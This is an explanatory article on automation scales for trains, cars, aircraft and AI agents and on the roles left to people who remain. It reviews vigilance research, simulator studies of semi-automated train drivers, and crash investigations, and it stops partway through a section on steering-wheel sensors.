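# What each grade of automation demands of the people who remain: trains, aircraft, cars and AI agents

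## How automation scales divide the work between people and machines

Automation transfers tasks from people to machines, but rarely a whole job. A metro train may accelerate and brake by itself while someone in the cab watches the track. A car may steer itself along a motorway as long as the driver stays ready to take the wheel. Engineers and regulators describe these divisions of work with automation scales, which are ranked lists of grades that run from "a person does everything" to "the machine does everything". Railways and road vehicles each have their own scale. In the last few years, researchers have proposed several more for AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out a task over many steps.

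The idea of grading automation is fairly old. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risk of AI agents that organisations build for themselves, traces it to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Most such scales describe the machine, but each grade also implies a job for the people who remain, and that job changes from grade to grade in ways the numbering doesn't show.

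### Trains

The rail scale is the Grade of Automation, or GoA. The current international standard for urban lines, the IEC's *Railway applications* (2025), covers GoA1 to GoA4. GoA0, the grade below them, is driving on sight. Two systems account for most of the differences between the lower grades. Automatic train protection (ATP) brakes the train if it exceeds a speed or signal limit, whoever is driving. Automatic train operation (ATO) starts, drives and stops the train.

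The table below condenses the one in *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), in which the Office of Rail and Road, the British rail regulator, gives guidance on trains without staff.

| Function | GoA0 (on sight) | GoA1 (non-automated) | GoA2 (semi-automated) | GoA3 (driverless) | GoA4 (unattended) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping trains apart | Staff | System | System | System | System |
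| Keeping to a safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by the system | System | System | System |
| Starting and stopping | Staff | Staff | Staff responsible, ATO does the work | System | System |
| Watching the track for obstacles and people | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
| Doors and safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting the train into or out of service | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
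| Disruptions and emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System, control-centre staff, or both |

In the GoA2 entry for starting and stopping, the regulator marks acceleration and braking as a staff responsibility but notes that a technical system may carry them out. On GoA2 lines, a technical system does. Niels Brandenburger, a human factors researcher at the German Aerospace Center, explains in the European Union Agency for Railways' *The Changing Role of Staff in Automated Railway Operation* that ATO adjusts the speed while the driver stays in the cab to monitor the instruments and the track. The driver is therefore responsible for acceleration and braking that ATO carries out.

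At GoA3 the cab is empty, but an attendant travels with the passengers. According to Brandenburger's summary, the attendant only checks that the doors have closed, while in the regulator's table staff also handle emergencies. London's Docklands Light Railway, which opened in 1987, roughly matches this grade. The Office of Rail and Road adds that the line could technically run at GoA4 if required, so a line's grade depends partly on how its operator chooses to use the equipment.

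*Automation in Railway* (Naumann and Thomas-Friedrich, 2024) describes a further job that the table barely shows, the "remote train operator" for GoA3 and GoA4, who works in a control room and looks after all the trains in an area. If an automatic train stops because animals have wandered onto the line, the operator receives a request to take over, judges the scene through a camera at the front of the train, drives it clear, and returns it to automatic running. If that fails at GoA4, technicians have to travel to the train, because nobody on board can help.

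### Cars

Road vehicles have a standard that engineers call J3016, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE is an engineering association that writes vehicle standards. Its six levels, with the human duties given in a one-page chart from SAE International (2021), are these:

- **Level 0, no driving automation:** the human drives, with at most warnings and momentary help such as emergency braking.
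- **Level 1, driver assistance:** the human drives and constantly supervises a feature that handles either steering or speed.
- **Level 2, partial automation:** the human constantly supervises a feature that handles both, and must steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it.
- **Level 3, conditional automation:** the human may stop driving while the feature is on, but must drive when it issues a request.
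- **Level 4, high automation:** the human never has to take over, though the feature works only under limited conditions.
- **Level 5, full automation:** the human never has to take over, under any conditions.

The most important boundary for the person is between levels 2 and 3. The chart, which PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reproduces for the public, says that someone using a level 2 feature is driving even with both feet off the pedals, while someone using a level 3 feature is not driving, even in the driver's seat, but is a "fallback-ready user". FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, defines this role more strictly than the chart suggests. The user must be qualified and able to drive, and must respond to an evident failure of the vehicle as well as to a request. Designers of level 4 and 5 features do not assume that such a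 user is present.

The levels apply to whichever feature is engaged, so the same car can be at level 2 on the motorway and level 0 in the next street. They also describe the role that the design expects of a person, which may differ from what the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control switched on still has the role of driver but is neglecting it. This is sensible for a standard, but a level is therefore no evidence that people can do what it requires of them.

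### Flight decks

Aviation has no official ladder. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025), from the US aviation regulator, acknowledges that the field lacks standard terminology and warns against grading whole aircraft at all, since designers automate particular tasks. The regulator proposes four categories, to apply task by task:

- Assistive automation helps the pilot do the task.
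- Supervised automation does the task while the pilot monitors it, ready to correct it or take over.
- Alternative automation needs no supervision while it runs, but may not work in all conditions, and the pilot does the task in the others.
- Autonomous automation needs no supervision and leaves the pilot no means of doing the task.

An airliner has several automated systems. The flight director displays guidance for the pilot to follow, the autopilot moves the flight controls, the autothrottle sets engine thrust, and the flight management system holds the programmed route. Pilots switch these on in various combinations, which are more like a set of options than a series of ascending levels. The FAA circular *Flightpath Management* (AC 120-123, 2022) gives examples that include a flight director alone, an autothrottle alone, an autopilot without autothrottle, and everything off.

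The autopilot has modes, which are the rules it applies at a given moment, such as holding a heading, descending at a set rate or following the programmed route. One mode controls the sideways path and another the vertical path, and a small display called the flight mode annunciator shows which are active. A pilot who knows only that the autopilot is on therefore knows little about what it is doing. ACT ARC, an FAA advisory committee on airline training, argues in a paper that calling out the mode matters less than understanding what it will do to the aircraft and which mode will come next.

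Two pilots share this work. The pilot flying controls the flight path, by hand or through the autopilot. The pilot monitoring checks the path and the other pilot's actions, and usually has other duties as well. The *Report of the PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation WG* (2013), by a joint FAA and industry group, found that airlines differed markedly in which pilot typed entries into the flight management system, worked the autopilot's control panel, and handled the radio and the checklists. Checking procedures also varied, with some airlines having one pilot calculate the take-off performance and the other check the result, while others required two independent calculations.

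The title "pilot flying" can also be misleading. According to the Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General's *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), airline pilots now spend most of their time monitoring flight deck systems, and ACT ARC treats monitoring as a duty both pilots share at all times. When the autopilot is engaged, the pilot flying mostly monitors too, but has priority in taking the controls.

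### AI agents

The most useful scale here for AI agents names each of its five levels after the user's role. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement. The paper applies all five levels to one request, a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the agent's model and tools the same at each level.

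1. **Operator.** The user plans the work and does much of it. The agent suggests search queries, summarises a page on request and completes lines of code, but takes no action that the user has not called for or approved.
2. **Collaborator.** The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and they divide the tasks. The user might keep the data analysis and hand over the reading. If the agent starts looping or inventing references, the user can take over its share at any time.
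3. **Consultant.** The agent leads and the user supplies expertise and preferences. The user can pause the agent, comment and request changes, but may have no way to edit its output or take control directly.
4. **Approver.** The agent involves the user only when it meets an obstacle that it cannot resolve, such as a missing password, a failure that halts the work or a consequential action that needs a signature. A request of that last kind, for approval of a single action, is a permission prompt.
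5. **Observer.** The agent decides everything. The user can read activity logs and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a decision by the developer, separate from capability, because the same agent can run at any of the five levels. A very capable agent that must consult its user before every action has low autonomy. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, which has no obvious equivalent in a train cab.

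Agent scales can use the same terms for different roles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a comparison of many such scales, covers one by Morris and colleagues in which "consultant" and "collaborator" describe the AI rather than the human. The AI consultant in that scale acts only when a human calls on it, so the human would be an operator in the scheme of Feng and colleagues.

### Five jobs that remain

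Residual roles are the jobs left to people after a machine takes over part of the work. The same few appear in all four fields under different names. An **active operator** does the task, perhaps with help. A **monitor** watches a running machine and must notice its failures unprompted. A **fallback** may do other things but must take control when the machine requests it. An **on-site attendant** travels with the machine and deals with passengers, doors and any trouble. A **remote operator** helps or drives one or more machines from a control room. One person may hold several of these roles in a single shift.

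| Residual role | Rail | Road | Flight deck | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active operator | Driver at GoA0 and GoA1 | Driver at levels 0 and 1 | Pilot flying by hand; assistive automation | Operator; collaborator, for the user's own share |
| Monitor | Driver at GoA2 | Driver at level 2 | Both pilots with the autopilot on; supervised automation | Collaborator, for the agent's share; observer |
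| Fallback | Remote train operator, when a train requests help | Fallback-ready user at level 3 | Pilot with alternative automation | Approver and consultant, loosely |
| On-site attendant | Train attendant at GoA3 | None in the SAE levels | Cabin crew, outside the FAA categories | None |
| Remote operator | Control-room staff at GoA3 and GoA4 | Remote staff supporting driverless cars | Remote pilot of one or more aircraft | A person supervising many running agents, loosely |

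Several of these matches are loose, and the worst mistake would be to line the scales up by number. GoA3 and SAE level 3 share a digit and little else. The level 3 user sits at the controls and must be able to drive when the request comes. The GoA3 attendant is somewhere among the passengers, and the basic design does not require that person to drive at all. (German researchers are studying an enlarged version of the job, in which the attendant drives a disrupted train from a tablet. That would bring the two closer.)

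GoA2 and SAE level 2 are a closer match, since both leave a person at the controls watching the track or road ahead. But from GoA1 upwards the railway's systems keep trains apart, as the first table shows, and a level 2 driver has no such system as backup.

The AI column is the weakest. A fallback driver takes over the whole task while the car is moving, whereas an approver usually answers one question while the agent waits, and the agent then carries on. An observer, like a monitor, has to spot trouble unprompted, but can only shut everything down, while a GoA2 driver or an airline pilot can take control and finish the journey. Nearly everyone who uses an AI agent is already at a distance from its work, so distance alone does not distinguish a remote operator. The remote operator's problem of dividing attention among many machines does carry over to AI agents.

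Remote work with road vehicles includes more than one job. TRL's *Remote operation of CAVs*, by a British transport research group, separates remote assistance from remote control. FAME's *User* (2025), following the SAE standard, lists a "remote assistant" and a "driverless operation dispatcher" alongside the driver, the passenger and the fallback-ready user. Someone who drives remotely counts as a driver.

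### Skill, vigilance and authority

The jobs differ in what they require, and three demands cover most of the difference.

**Skill** is the knowledge and practised ability that the job needs. For anyone who might have to take over, this includes being able to do the machine's part, possibly after months of not doing it. **Vigilance** is sustained attention to something that seldom changes, close enough to catch a rare failure without a prompt. A monitor's job is mostly vigilance, while a fallback's job in principle needs much less of it because the machine is supposed to raise the alarm.

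**Authority** is the recognised right to stop, overrule or redirect the machine, and the practical means to do so. A person can have one without the other. The consultant in Feng and colleagues' scheme, for example, may have the right to object but no control that takes the work away from the agent. Railways tend to define authority explicitly. Under Office of Rail and Road guidance, when an obstacle detector has stopped a GoA4 train, only an authorised and competent person may let it continue, and that person must first record the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on.

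### Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation"

None of the scales explains why people end up with these particular jobs. The classic account is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. It argues that automating a process can enlarge the human operator's problems when the aim was to remove them. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, describe this kind of irony as a solution that makes the problem worse, and they apply the same criticism to training and procedures.

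Bainbridge argues that designers see the operator as unreliable and inefficient, and so try to design the operator out. Designers' own errors also cause operating problems. The larger difficulty is that designers can automate only what they know how to automate, and the operator must do the rest. Bainbridge calls what remains "an arbitrary collection of tasks" and says designers often give little thought to supporting whoever does them. A later example is the reduction of airliner crews from three to two. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group noted that automation had not absorbed all of the flight engineer's work, and that the two pilots had to do the rest as well as fly the aircraft.

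The people who remain in an automated plant have two duties. They monitor the automatic system, and when it goes wrong, they take over or call someone who can. Bainbridge discusses the second duty first.

Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new setting with few actions, while a novice overshoots and the process swings around the target. After a long period of only monitoring, an expert may have become a novice again. An operator who is out of practice also cannot easily tell whether a fault in the plant or their own recent clumsy correction caused an odd reading. Takeovers usually happen when something is already wrong, so the operator needs to be more skilled and less busy than average.

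It also requires two kinds of knowledge. The first is a long-term understanding of the process, which develops through use and feedback and is harder to recall the less often people need it. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the day were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. The second is an up-to-date picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture, but someone who must act at once has to decide without it.

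Monitoring is harder than it looks. Bainbridge concluded from wartime and post-war vigilance research that people cannot effectively watch a nearly unchanging display for more than about half an hour. Monitoring therefore requires an alarm, but somebody still has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this problem, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

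A harder problem is that the owners installed the computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, yet they now want the operator to check its decisions. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". A person cannot check a calculation in real time if it runs faster and weighs more factors than they can follow. The operator can judge only whether the result seems acceptable, and it is unclear how far to trust that judgement if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision.

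These steps lead to the paper's central claim that automation can make the hard parts of a job harder by taking away the easy parts, because the routine work kept the operator practised and informed. The most reliable systems, where people hardly ever need to step in, may therefore need the greatest spending on operator training.

The paper offers more argument than evidence. It relies on a modest number of earlier studies and the occasional anecdote, such as one about a plant where managers had to be present at night or the operators would switch the process to manual. The strength of its argument also depends on circumstances that Bainbridge names. Where alarms are frequent, operators get practice through their ordinary work. Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should shut itself down, which mostly removes the difficulty of a sudden takeover. An aircraft in flight cannot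 do this. A metro train usually can, though stopping a train full of passengers creates other problems, and an AI agent that can pause between steps often can too. Pausing helps much less with checking, since the person still has to judge work that the machine may do faster or better.

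## Why people miss failures in a machine they are watching

A person monitoring a machine has to catch its failures unprompted. They must be looking at the right display or stretch of track, notice that something there has changed, judge that the change is a fault and not ordinary variation, and then act. Whichever step goes wrong, an observer sees only that the machine failed and the person did nothing. Psychologists have spent about 75 years trying to work out which step is to blame. The answer matters because a measure that helps with one step may do nothing for another.

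### Mackworth's clock

The research grew out of a problem that the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to investigate in 1943, when British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Mackworth replaced the radar with a simpler but equally monotonous task. Observers watched a six-inch pointer move round a plain white face in equal steps, one per second, and had to report each time it skipped a step, which happened only now and then.

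In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev describes the design of the study Mackworth published in 1948. Twelve skips occurred in every 20 minutes, or about one in every hundred movements. Sessions lasted one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Two further versions gave the observer something else to attend to during a two-hour watch. In one, the observer also waited for instructions by telephone and received a single message after an hour, encouraging them to try harder. In the other, a second display showed an aircraft that would enter a supposed danger zone after an hour, and the observer was told to expect more signals then.

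Observers missed many more skips after the first half hour, and their performance stayed low for the rest of the watch. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. A half-hour break restored performance fully. The telephone message improved performance sharply, although waiting for it had made people worse overall. The danger-zone warning had no effect.

*The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since Mackworth, treats the telephone call as an interruption. On that reading, the call helped because it broke up the watch, and its content mattered little. The review adds that telling observers how well they were doing also reduced or removed the decrement, while urging them to be especially attentive did not. The telephone condition alone can't show whether the interruption or the encouragement helped, because the one message provided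 both.

Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective watching comes from this research, but the decline in detection is milder than that limit suggests. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 studies of simple visual signals. For static signals, such as a spot of light appearing, the decline was small and essentially complete after about 35 minutes. It was larger for moving signals like Mackworth's pointer, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes on top of any loss of attention. Most of the decline has therefore happened by about half an hour, and people still detect signals after that.

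Teichner also harshly criticized the quality of the data. Most experimenters had given their observers hardly any practice, and few had measured how often a fresh observer would detect the same signal. Many reported averages over 10 to 30 minutes, which hid the part of the watch when performance changed fastest.

### Failing to see and being reluctant to report

A watcher's detection rate can fall because they have become worse at telling a failure from normal operation, or just less willing to report one. The rate alone doesn't show which, but signal detection theory separates these two causes. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) gives a short introduction to the theory.

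Suppose that at each moment the display gives the watcher some amount of evidence that the machine has failed. The amount varies at random and is higher on average when the machine has failed. But a working machine sometimes looks odd and a failed one sometimes looks normal, so the evidence in the two cases forms two overlapping bell curves. The distance between their centres, in standard deviations, is the watcher's **sensitivity**, or d′. The watcher reports a failure whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold called the **criterion**. A correct report is a hit, and a report when nothing is wrong is a false alarm.

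Sensitivity can be calculated from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a bell curve. The table applies the formula to a hypothetical watcher whose hit rate falls from 80% to 60%, under two assumptions about false alarms.

| | Start of watch | End of watch, false alarms fall | End of watch, false alarms unchanged |
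|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 1% | 5% |
| z(hit rate) | 0.842 | 0.253 | 0.253 |
| z(false alarm rate) | −1.645 | −2.326 | −1.645 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 2.49 | 2.58 | 1.90 |
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the healthy average | 1.645 | 2.326 | 1.645 |

In both cases the watcher misses twice as many failures at the end as at the start. When false alarms fall too, d′, which measures how well the watcher can tell a failure from normal running, stays at about 2.5. The watcher has only become much more reluctant to report. At the start, the watcher reported a reading if it was at least 2.7 times as likely to come from a failed machine as from a healthy one. By the end, it has to be more than 14 times as likely. When false alarms stay at 5%, the threshold for reporting hasn't moved, and the watcher has become worse at seeing failures.

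These two problems need different remedies. If sensitivity has fallen, it makes sense to improve the display so that failures stand out, or to replace the watcher with someone rested. A reluctant watcher can already see the evidence, and is more likely to respond to feedback about missed failures, or to an assurance that nobody will get into trouble for stopping the machine needlessly. Lowering the watcher's threshold will also lead to more false alarms, which on a railway could mean a train braking hard for nothing.

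Growing reluctance to report signals may even be a sensible adjustment. Klein and Feltmate describe a theory that observers start out expecting more signals than they get, then report fewer to match the real rate. An analysis of 30 published studies supported it. Teichner had noted that signals usually came much more often in practice sessions than in the real watch, which would lead observers to expect too many at first. A person watching a very reliable machine has good reason to doubt any single odd reading. This only becomes a problem when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm and the watcher's threshold for reporting doesn't reflect that.

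### Which explanation is right

Researchers have disagreed since 1963 about whether people miss more signals over time because they become less sensitive to them or because they apply a stricter criterion for reporting them. That year, one pair of experimenters attributed the decline to a stricter criterion, and another pair, using a clock hand that moved continuously and sometimes paused, found a real loss of sensitivity. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies seemed to show that sensitivity losses were common. More recent critics have argued that many of these losses are an artefact. Most observers in these experiments raise almost no false alarms to begin with, so their false alarm rate can't fall much further. A stricter criterion then shows up only as fewer hits, which looks just like a loss of sensitivity.

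The critics tested this by asking people to spot the names of four-legged animals in a stream of words. One group also saw the names of other creatures, which led to false alarms. Looking only at responses to the targets and these decoys, the researchers found that people became more reluctant to respond over time but no less able to tell the two apart. Klein and Feltmate think this is too little evidence to dismiss sensitivity losses in all tasks, and note that the critics left out much of the older literature.

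The person may also stop paying attention for part of the watch. Someone who has looked away or is daydreaming produces neither hits nor false alarms, and in the averages this can look like a stricter criterion combined with a loss of sensitivity. One recent analysis found evidence of all three: lapses of attention, a stricter criterion and a loss of sensitivity. When other researchers applied the same method to a larger data set, lapses replaced the apparent loss of sensitivity. If lapses are a large part of the problem, breaks and interruptions are the obvious remedy, which fits what Mackworth found.

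Lapses of attention and a stricter criterion for reporting a failure therefore seem better supported than a general loss of the ability to see failures, though the balance probably varies with the task. Signal detection theory is also hard to apply to people who monitor machines at work. Teichner rejected it for vigilance research partly because observers raise so few false alarms, and a driver or pilot may raise none for months. Their employer can count the misses that come to light but has no false alarm rate to compare them with.

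### Complacency

Mackworth's basic task left observers with nothing to do except watch, but most monitors have other work, which creates a separate problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants kept the aircraft on course by hand and managed its fuel while an automatic routine looked for system malfunctions. They were supposed to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability either stayed constant, at a low or a high level, or switched between the two every ten minutes.

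When people had other tasks to do while monitoring an automated routine, after about 20 minutes they were substantially worse at catching its failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whatever the routine's reliability.

Participants who had other work probably gave it the attention that the automatic routine no longer seemed to need. The display is a less likely cause, since people could see the failures well when monitoring was their only task. People may keep checking a routine if its reliability keeps changing. The experiment compared constant with varying reliability, so it supports a narrower claim than "people trust good machines too much".

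Calling this "complacency" also goes beyond what the experiment measured. The word implies that people check a machine less often than its failure rate warrants. Someone with three tasks can't watch everything, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention sensibly. To show complacency in this sense, an experimenter would have to work out how often people should check the machine, then compare that with how often they do. Parasuraman and colleagues' result does show that monitoring can suffer badly when it competes with manual work, as it does on most flight decks.

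### Pilots whose thoughts wander

Airline pilots behave somewhat differently from the people in either kind of experiment. Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler studied them in *Thoughts in Flight* (2014) and *Vigilance Impossible* (2015). For the first paper, they interrupted pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator to ask what they were thinking about. With more automation, pilots thought less about the immediate task and more about the rest of the flight, as designers of automation hope. But when everything was going to plan, they also thought more about things unrelated to flying.

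In the second paper, on routine monitoring, the pilots' performance did not show the steady decline over a long watch that the laboratory work would predict. They missed things when other duties interrupted them. When nothing interrupted them, they daydreamed a great deal, mostly at moments when it would do little harm. If no such moment came, they daydreamed anyway and missed things as a result.

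This makes it difficult to say whether someone monitoring a machine should have more or less to do. Extra duties take their attention away from the instruments, but without any, their mind wanders. It also suggests that in jobs where people can choose when to concentrate, the risk of missing a failure depends less on how long they have been on watch than on whether the failure coincides with a distraction or a daydream.

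### Boredom, fatigue, complacency and the decrement

People who write about automation often use these terms interchangeably, but the things they describe can occur together or separately.

Boredom is the feeling that a task isn't interesting enough to hold one's attention. A well-rested person can be bored within minutes and still catch every fault. Fatigue is a reduced capacity to work, caused by exertion or lack of sleep, and a driver may already be fatigued when they arrive at work. It lowers what Hemmerich and colleagues call arousal, the body's general readiness to react. They distinguish this from vigilance, which is directed at a particular thing. Complacency concerns how a person distributes their checks, so someone wide awake and busy can be complacent. The vigilance decrement is a measured decline in detection over the course of a watch, whatever the cause, which might be fatigue,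 lapses of attention or a stricter criterion for reporting a fault.

Sleepiness ratings don't show that people are missing signals, since people can be sleepy and still catch them, and people can also miss signals without being sleepy. Klein and Feltmate note that sleep loss makes the vigilance decrement worse, but a rested observer may still show one. Much of the evidence about train drivers measures one of these things but is easily mistaken for evidence about another.

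### What ATO takes from the train driver

The driver of a GoA2 train is probably the purest example of a monitor in everyday transport. *ATO Human Factors Impact Assessment Analysis Report* (Dressler, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European research programme Europe's Rail, describes task by task how the job would change. It starts from the current work of drivers of the X52 Regina passenger train on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, who operate at GoA1.

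These drivers regulate speed by hand. They let the train coast from an upper limit to a lower one, then accelerate again, which saves energy and reduces wear. They brake for stations and make up small delays by driving a little faster where it is safe. In autumn, when crushed leaves make the rails slippery, they accelerate more gently and brake earlier. ATO would take over nearly all of this. It would calculate the speed profile, recalculate it after a delay, stop the train at stations, and limit braking force when grip is poor.

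The driver would still close the doors, talk to the controller and passengers, and watch for people, animals and fallen branches on the line. The driver would also have the new tasks of following what ATO is doing, knowing whether it is engaged, and taking over after a fault or on entering a zone where it cannot run. If the driver fails to take over, the train brakes automatically, but this doesn't help if the driver fails to notice a person on the track.

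Adjusting speed by hand gives the driver constant feedback about the train and the rails. Dressler and colleagues expect drivers to receive less direct feedback under ATO and to have more trouble recognising that something is wrong. They also cite earlier work suggesting that, between stations, drivers will attend more to the train's systems than to the track. That would be unfortunate, because at GoA2 the systems already handle speed and separation, while the driver is still responsible for spotting obstacles.

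The researchers list the vigilance decrement, complacency, mental underload, loss of skill and slower reactions to faults among the likely effects. They predicted these effects from observations of current drivers and from other studies, and they say the predictions still need to be checked against real GoA2 operation through expert workshops or field observations.

### What simulator studies of GoA2 drivers have found

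The evidence from experiments with drivers is less clear. *Countering Train Driver Fatigue in Automatic Train Operation* (Brandenburger, Wittkowski and Naumann, 2017) compared manual and automated driving by studying 26 train drivers for two hours in a simulator. Fatigue rose significantly over time on both physiological measures and the drivers' own ratings, but the researchers found no effect of automation on it. Two hours of train driving may be tiring whether the driver or the automation controls the speed.

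A second study from the same group, *Automation in Railway Operations* by Brandenburger, Thomas-Friedrich and colleagues, had 29 professional drivers rate their workload from 0 to 200, where 100 was the level the driver considered ideal. The route began and ended with high-speed stretches under the European Train Control System (ETCS), which shows the permitted speed in the cab. On those stretches, 14 drivers drove manually and 15 monitored ATO. On the rural stretch in between, everyone drove manually with the older German protection system.

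| Condition | Average workload (100 = ideal) |
|---|---|
| Older protection system, manual driving | 95.9 |
| ETCS, manual driving | 75.0 |
| ETCS, with ATO | 65.7 |

Drivers with ATO were well below their own ideal, which supports the worry about underload. But they were not significantly below the drivers who controlled speed by hand under ETCS. Most of the drop had already appeared in manual driving, when the permitted speed moved from trackside signals to a screen in the cab. The comparison with the older system is also imperfect, because drivers rated that system after the rural stretch, where the maximum speed was 160 km/h, while the ETCS stretches allowed up to 280 km/h.

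Both studies have a weakness that could hide a real effect. ATO was new to the drivers, and Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that curiosity kept them more alert than they would be after a year of using it. With only 15 drivers in one group and 14 in the other, a moderate difference could also easily go undetected.

Neither result measures how well the drivers reacted. The workload paper cites Brandenburger and Jipp's *Effects of expertise for automatic train operations* (2017) and an older Australian conference paper as evidence that ATO leads to poorer performance and slower reactions to critical events. This finding is the most relevant to missed obstacles. It is compatible with the fatigue study, because a driver who is out of the rhythm of driving can react slowly without being more tired than a colleague at the controls.

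In *Multi-Sensor Vigilance Detection in Train Drivers*, Bosch, Hoyer and colleagues tested whether body sensors could detect a tired driver. Fourteen professional drivers each completed three fully automated drives in a simulator. They had only to respond to a dead man's handle, which checks that the driver is responsive, and sound the horn at objects on the track. During the second drive they also did a 55-minute memory task meant to tire them out. The researchers compared the third drive with the first on eight measures, including reaction time, blink duration, breathing rate, brain activity and self-reported sleepiness.

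Only heart rate variability, the variation in the time between heartbeats, differed significantly. Blinks, missed reminders from the handle and sleepiness showed large differences, but none was statistically significant with 14 drivers and a correction for testing eight measures at once. The heart result is hard to interpret because the paper predicts that fatigue will raise heart rate variability, reports that it fell, and also states that every measure changed in the expected direction.

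This study can't show that monitoring ATO causes fatigue, because all three drives were automated and a demanding memory task came in the middle. It also doesn't show that drivers reacted later to objects, since the difference in reaction time was not significant. It is useful for choosing which sensors to test in a larger trial.

### Two incidents on the London Underground

Accident reports provide evidence from real GoA2 service, but they can't compare it with manual driving as a simulator study can. Hunter and McDermid (2022), in *Investigating Human Error Within GoA-2 Metro Lines*, discuss two cases from 2018. In January, the closing doors of a Central line train trapped a passenger at Notting Hill Gate. The train dragged her about 75 metres along the platform and 15 metres into the tunnel, seriously injuring her. In September, a Jubilee line train ran for 56 seconds with ten doorways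 open and reached 62 km/h, though nobody fell out.

The Jubilee line driver, who had been dealing with a door problem, told investigators that he had "zoned out" and made "rushed decisions". The investigators thought a sudden change from low to high workload, fatigue or low blood sugar had probably made it harder for him to cope. The Notting Hill Gate investigators cited research showing that low workload and repetitive actions can make people respond automatically, so that they react faster but pay less attention and make more errors. Witnesses also told them that staying attentive in the job takes effort and that the job can lead drivers to rely on ATO.

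Hunter and McDermid attribute both incidents to microsleeps, which are brief involuntary episodes of sleep. The investigators they quote describe only low workload and poor attention, with fatigue as one possible factor in the Jubilee line case. A driver can also respond quickly and carelessly while fully awake.

Both incidents involved the doors, which are still the driver's job at GoA2, so neither is the usual case of a monitor failing to notice that the automatic driving has gone wrong. Long stretches of watching may therefore also make drivers worse at the tasks left to them. A driver who has had little to do between stations still has to check the platform properly at every stop.

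## Ways to keep a monitor alert in cars, cockpits and trains

The devices in everyday use measure something that usually goes with attention, not attention itself. A sensor in a car or train cab detects a sign such as a hand on the wheel or a foot on a pedal, and an alarm sounds when that sign is missing. Many people keep a hand or foot in place while thinking about something else. Other methods change the job, for instance by adding a second pilot or by making the rare signals that the person monitoring must catch more frequent.

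### Three crashes at level 2

The best evidence of how monitoring fails at SAE level 2 comes from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates crashes and can recommend changes but not order them.

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) covers a fatal crash in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. A Tesla on Autopilot, the company's level 2 system, steered out of its lane into the wedge of road where a ramp splits off and hit the crash cushion. The steering movement began 5.9 seconds and about 170 metres before impact, and the car detected no force from the driver's hands in that time (CollisionWeek, 2020). NTSB attributed the crash to Autopilot's limitations and to a driver who relied on it too much and was probably distracted by a phone game. It said the car's ineffective monitoring of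 the driver also contributed.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two nighttime crashes from early 2024 involving BlueCruise, Ford's level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain mapped highways. In San Antonio, Texas, a Ford hit a stationary Honda at about 75 mph (120 km/h) and killed the Honda's driver. In Philadelphia eight days later, another Ford hit a stationary car at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and pushed it into another car, killing the drivers of both. Neither the Fords nor their drivers braked or swerved, although in each case the car ahead had just avoided the stationary car.

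The Fords' failure to slow down was partly a design choice. Above 65 mph, Ford's cruise control does not brake for a vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving, because signs and bridges can look like stopped cars and cause needless braking. The owner's manual does not mention this particular limit. In signal detection terms, Ford set a strict criterion for braking and left the driver to respond to any stopped vehicles the system missed. The separate emergency braking system was switched on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect such systems to react reliably to a stationary car at that speed in the dark.

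### Steering-wheel sensors

The older way to check on a driver is to measure torque, the twisting force of their hands on the wheel. If the sensor detects none for a set time, the car warns the driver. In the version of BlueCruise that requires hands on the wheel, the first warning comes after 15 seconds.

The method produces both false alarms and misses. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from IIHS, a research institute funded by US insurers, describes a study in which 14 people new to partial automation drove a Tesla for a month. About half the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was not moving it enough.

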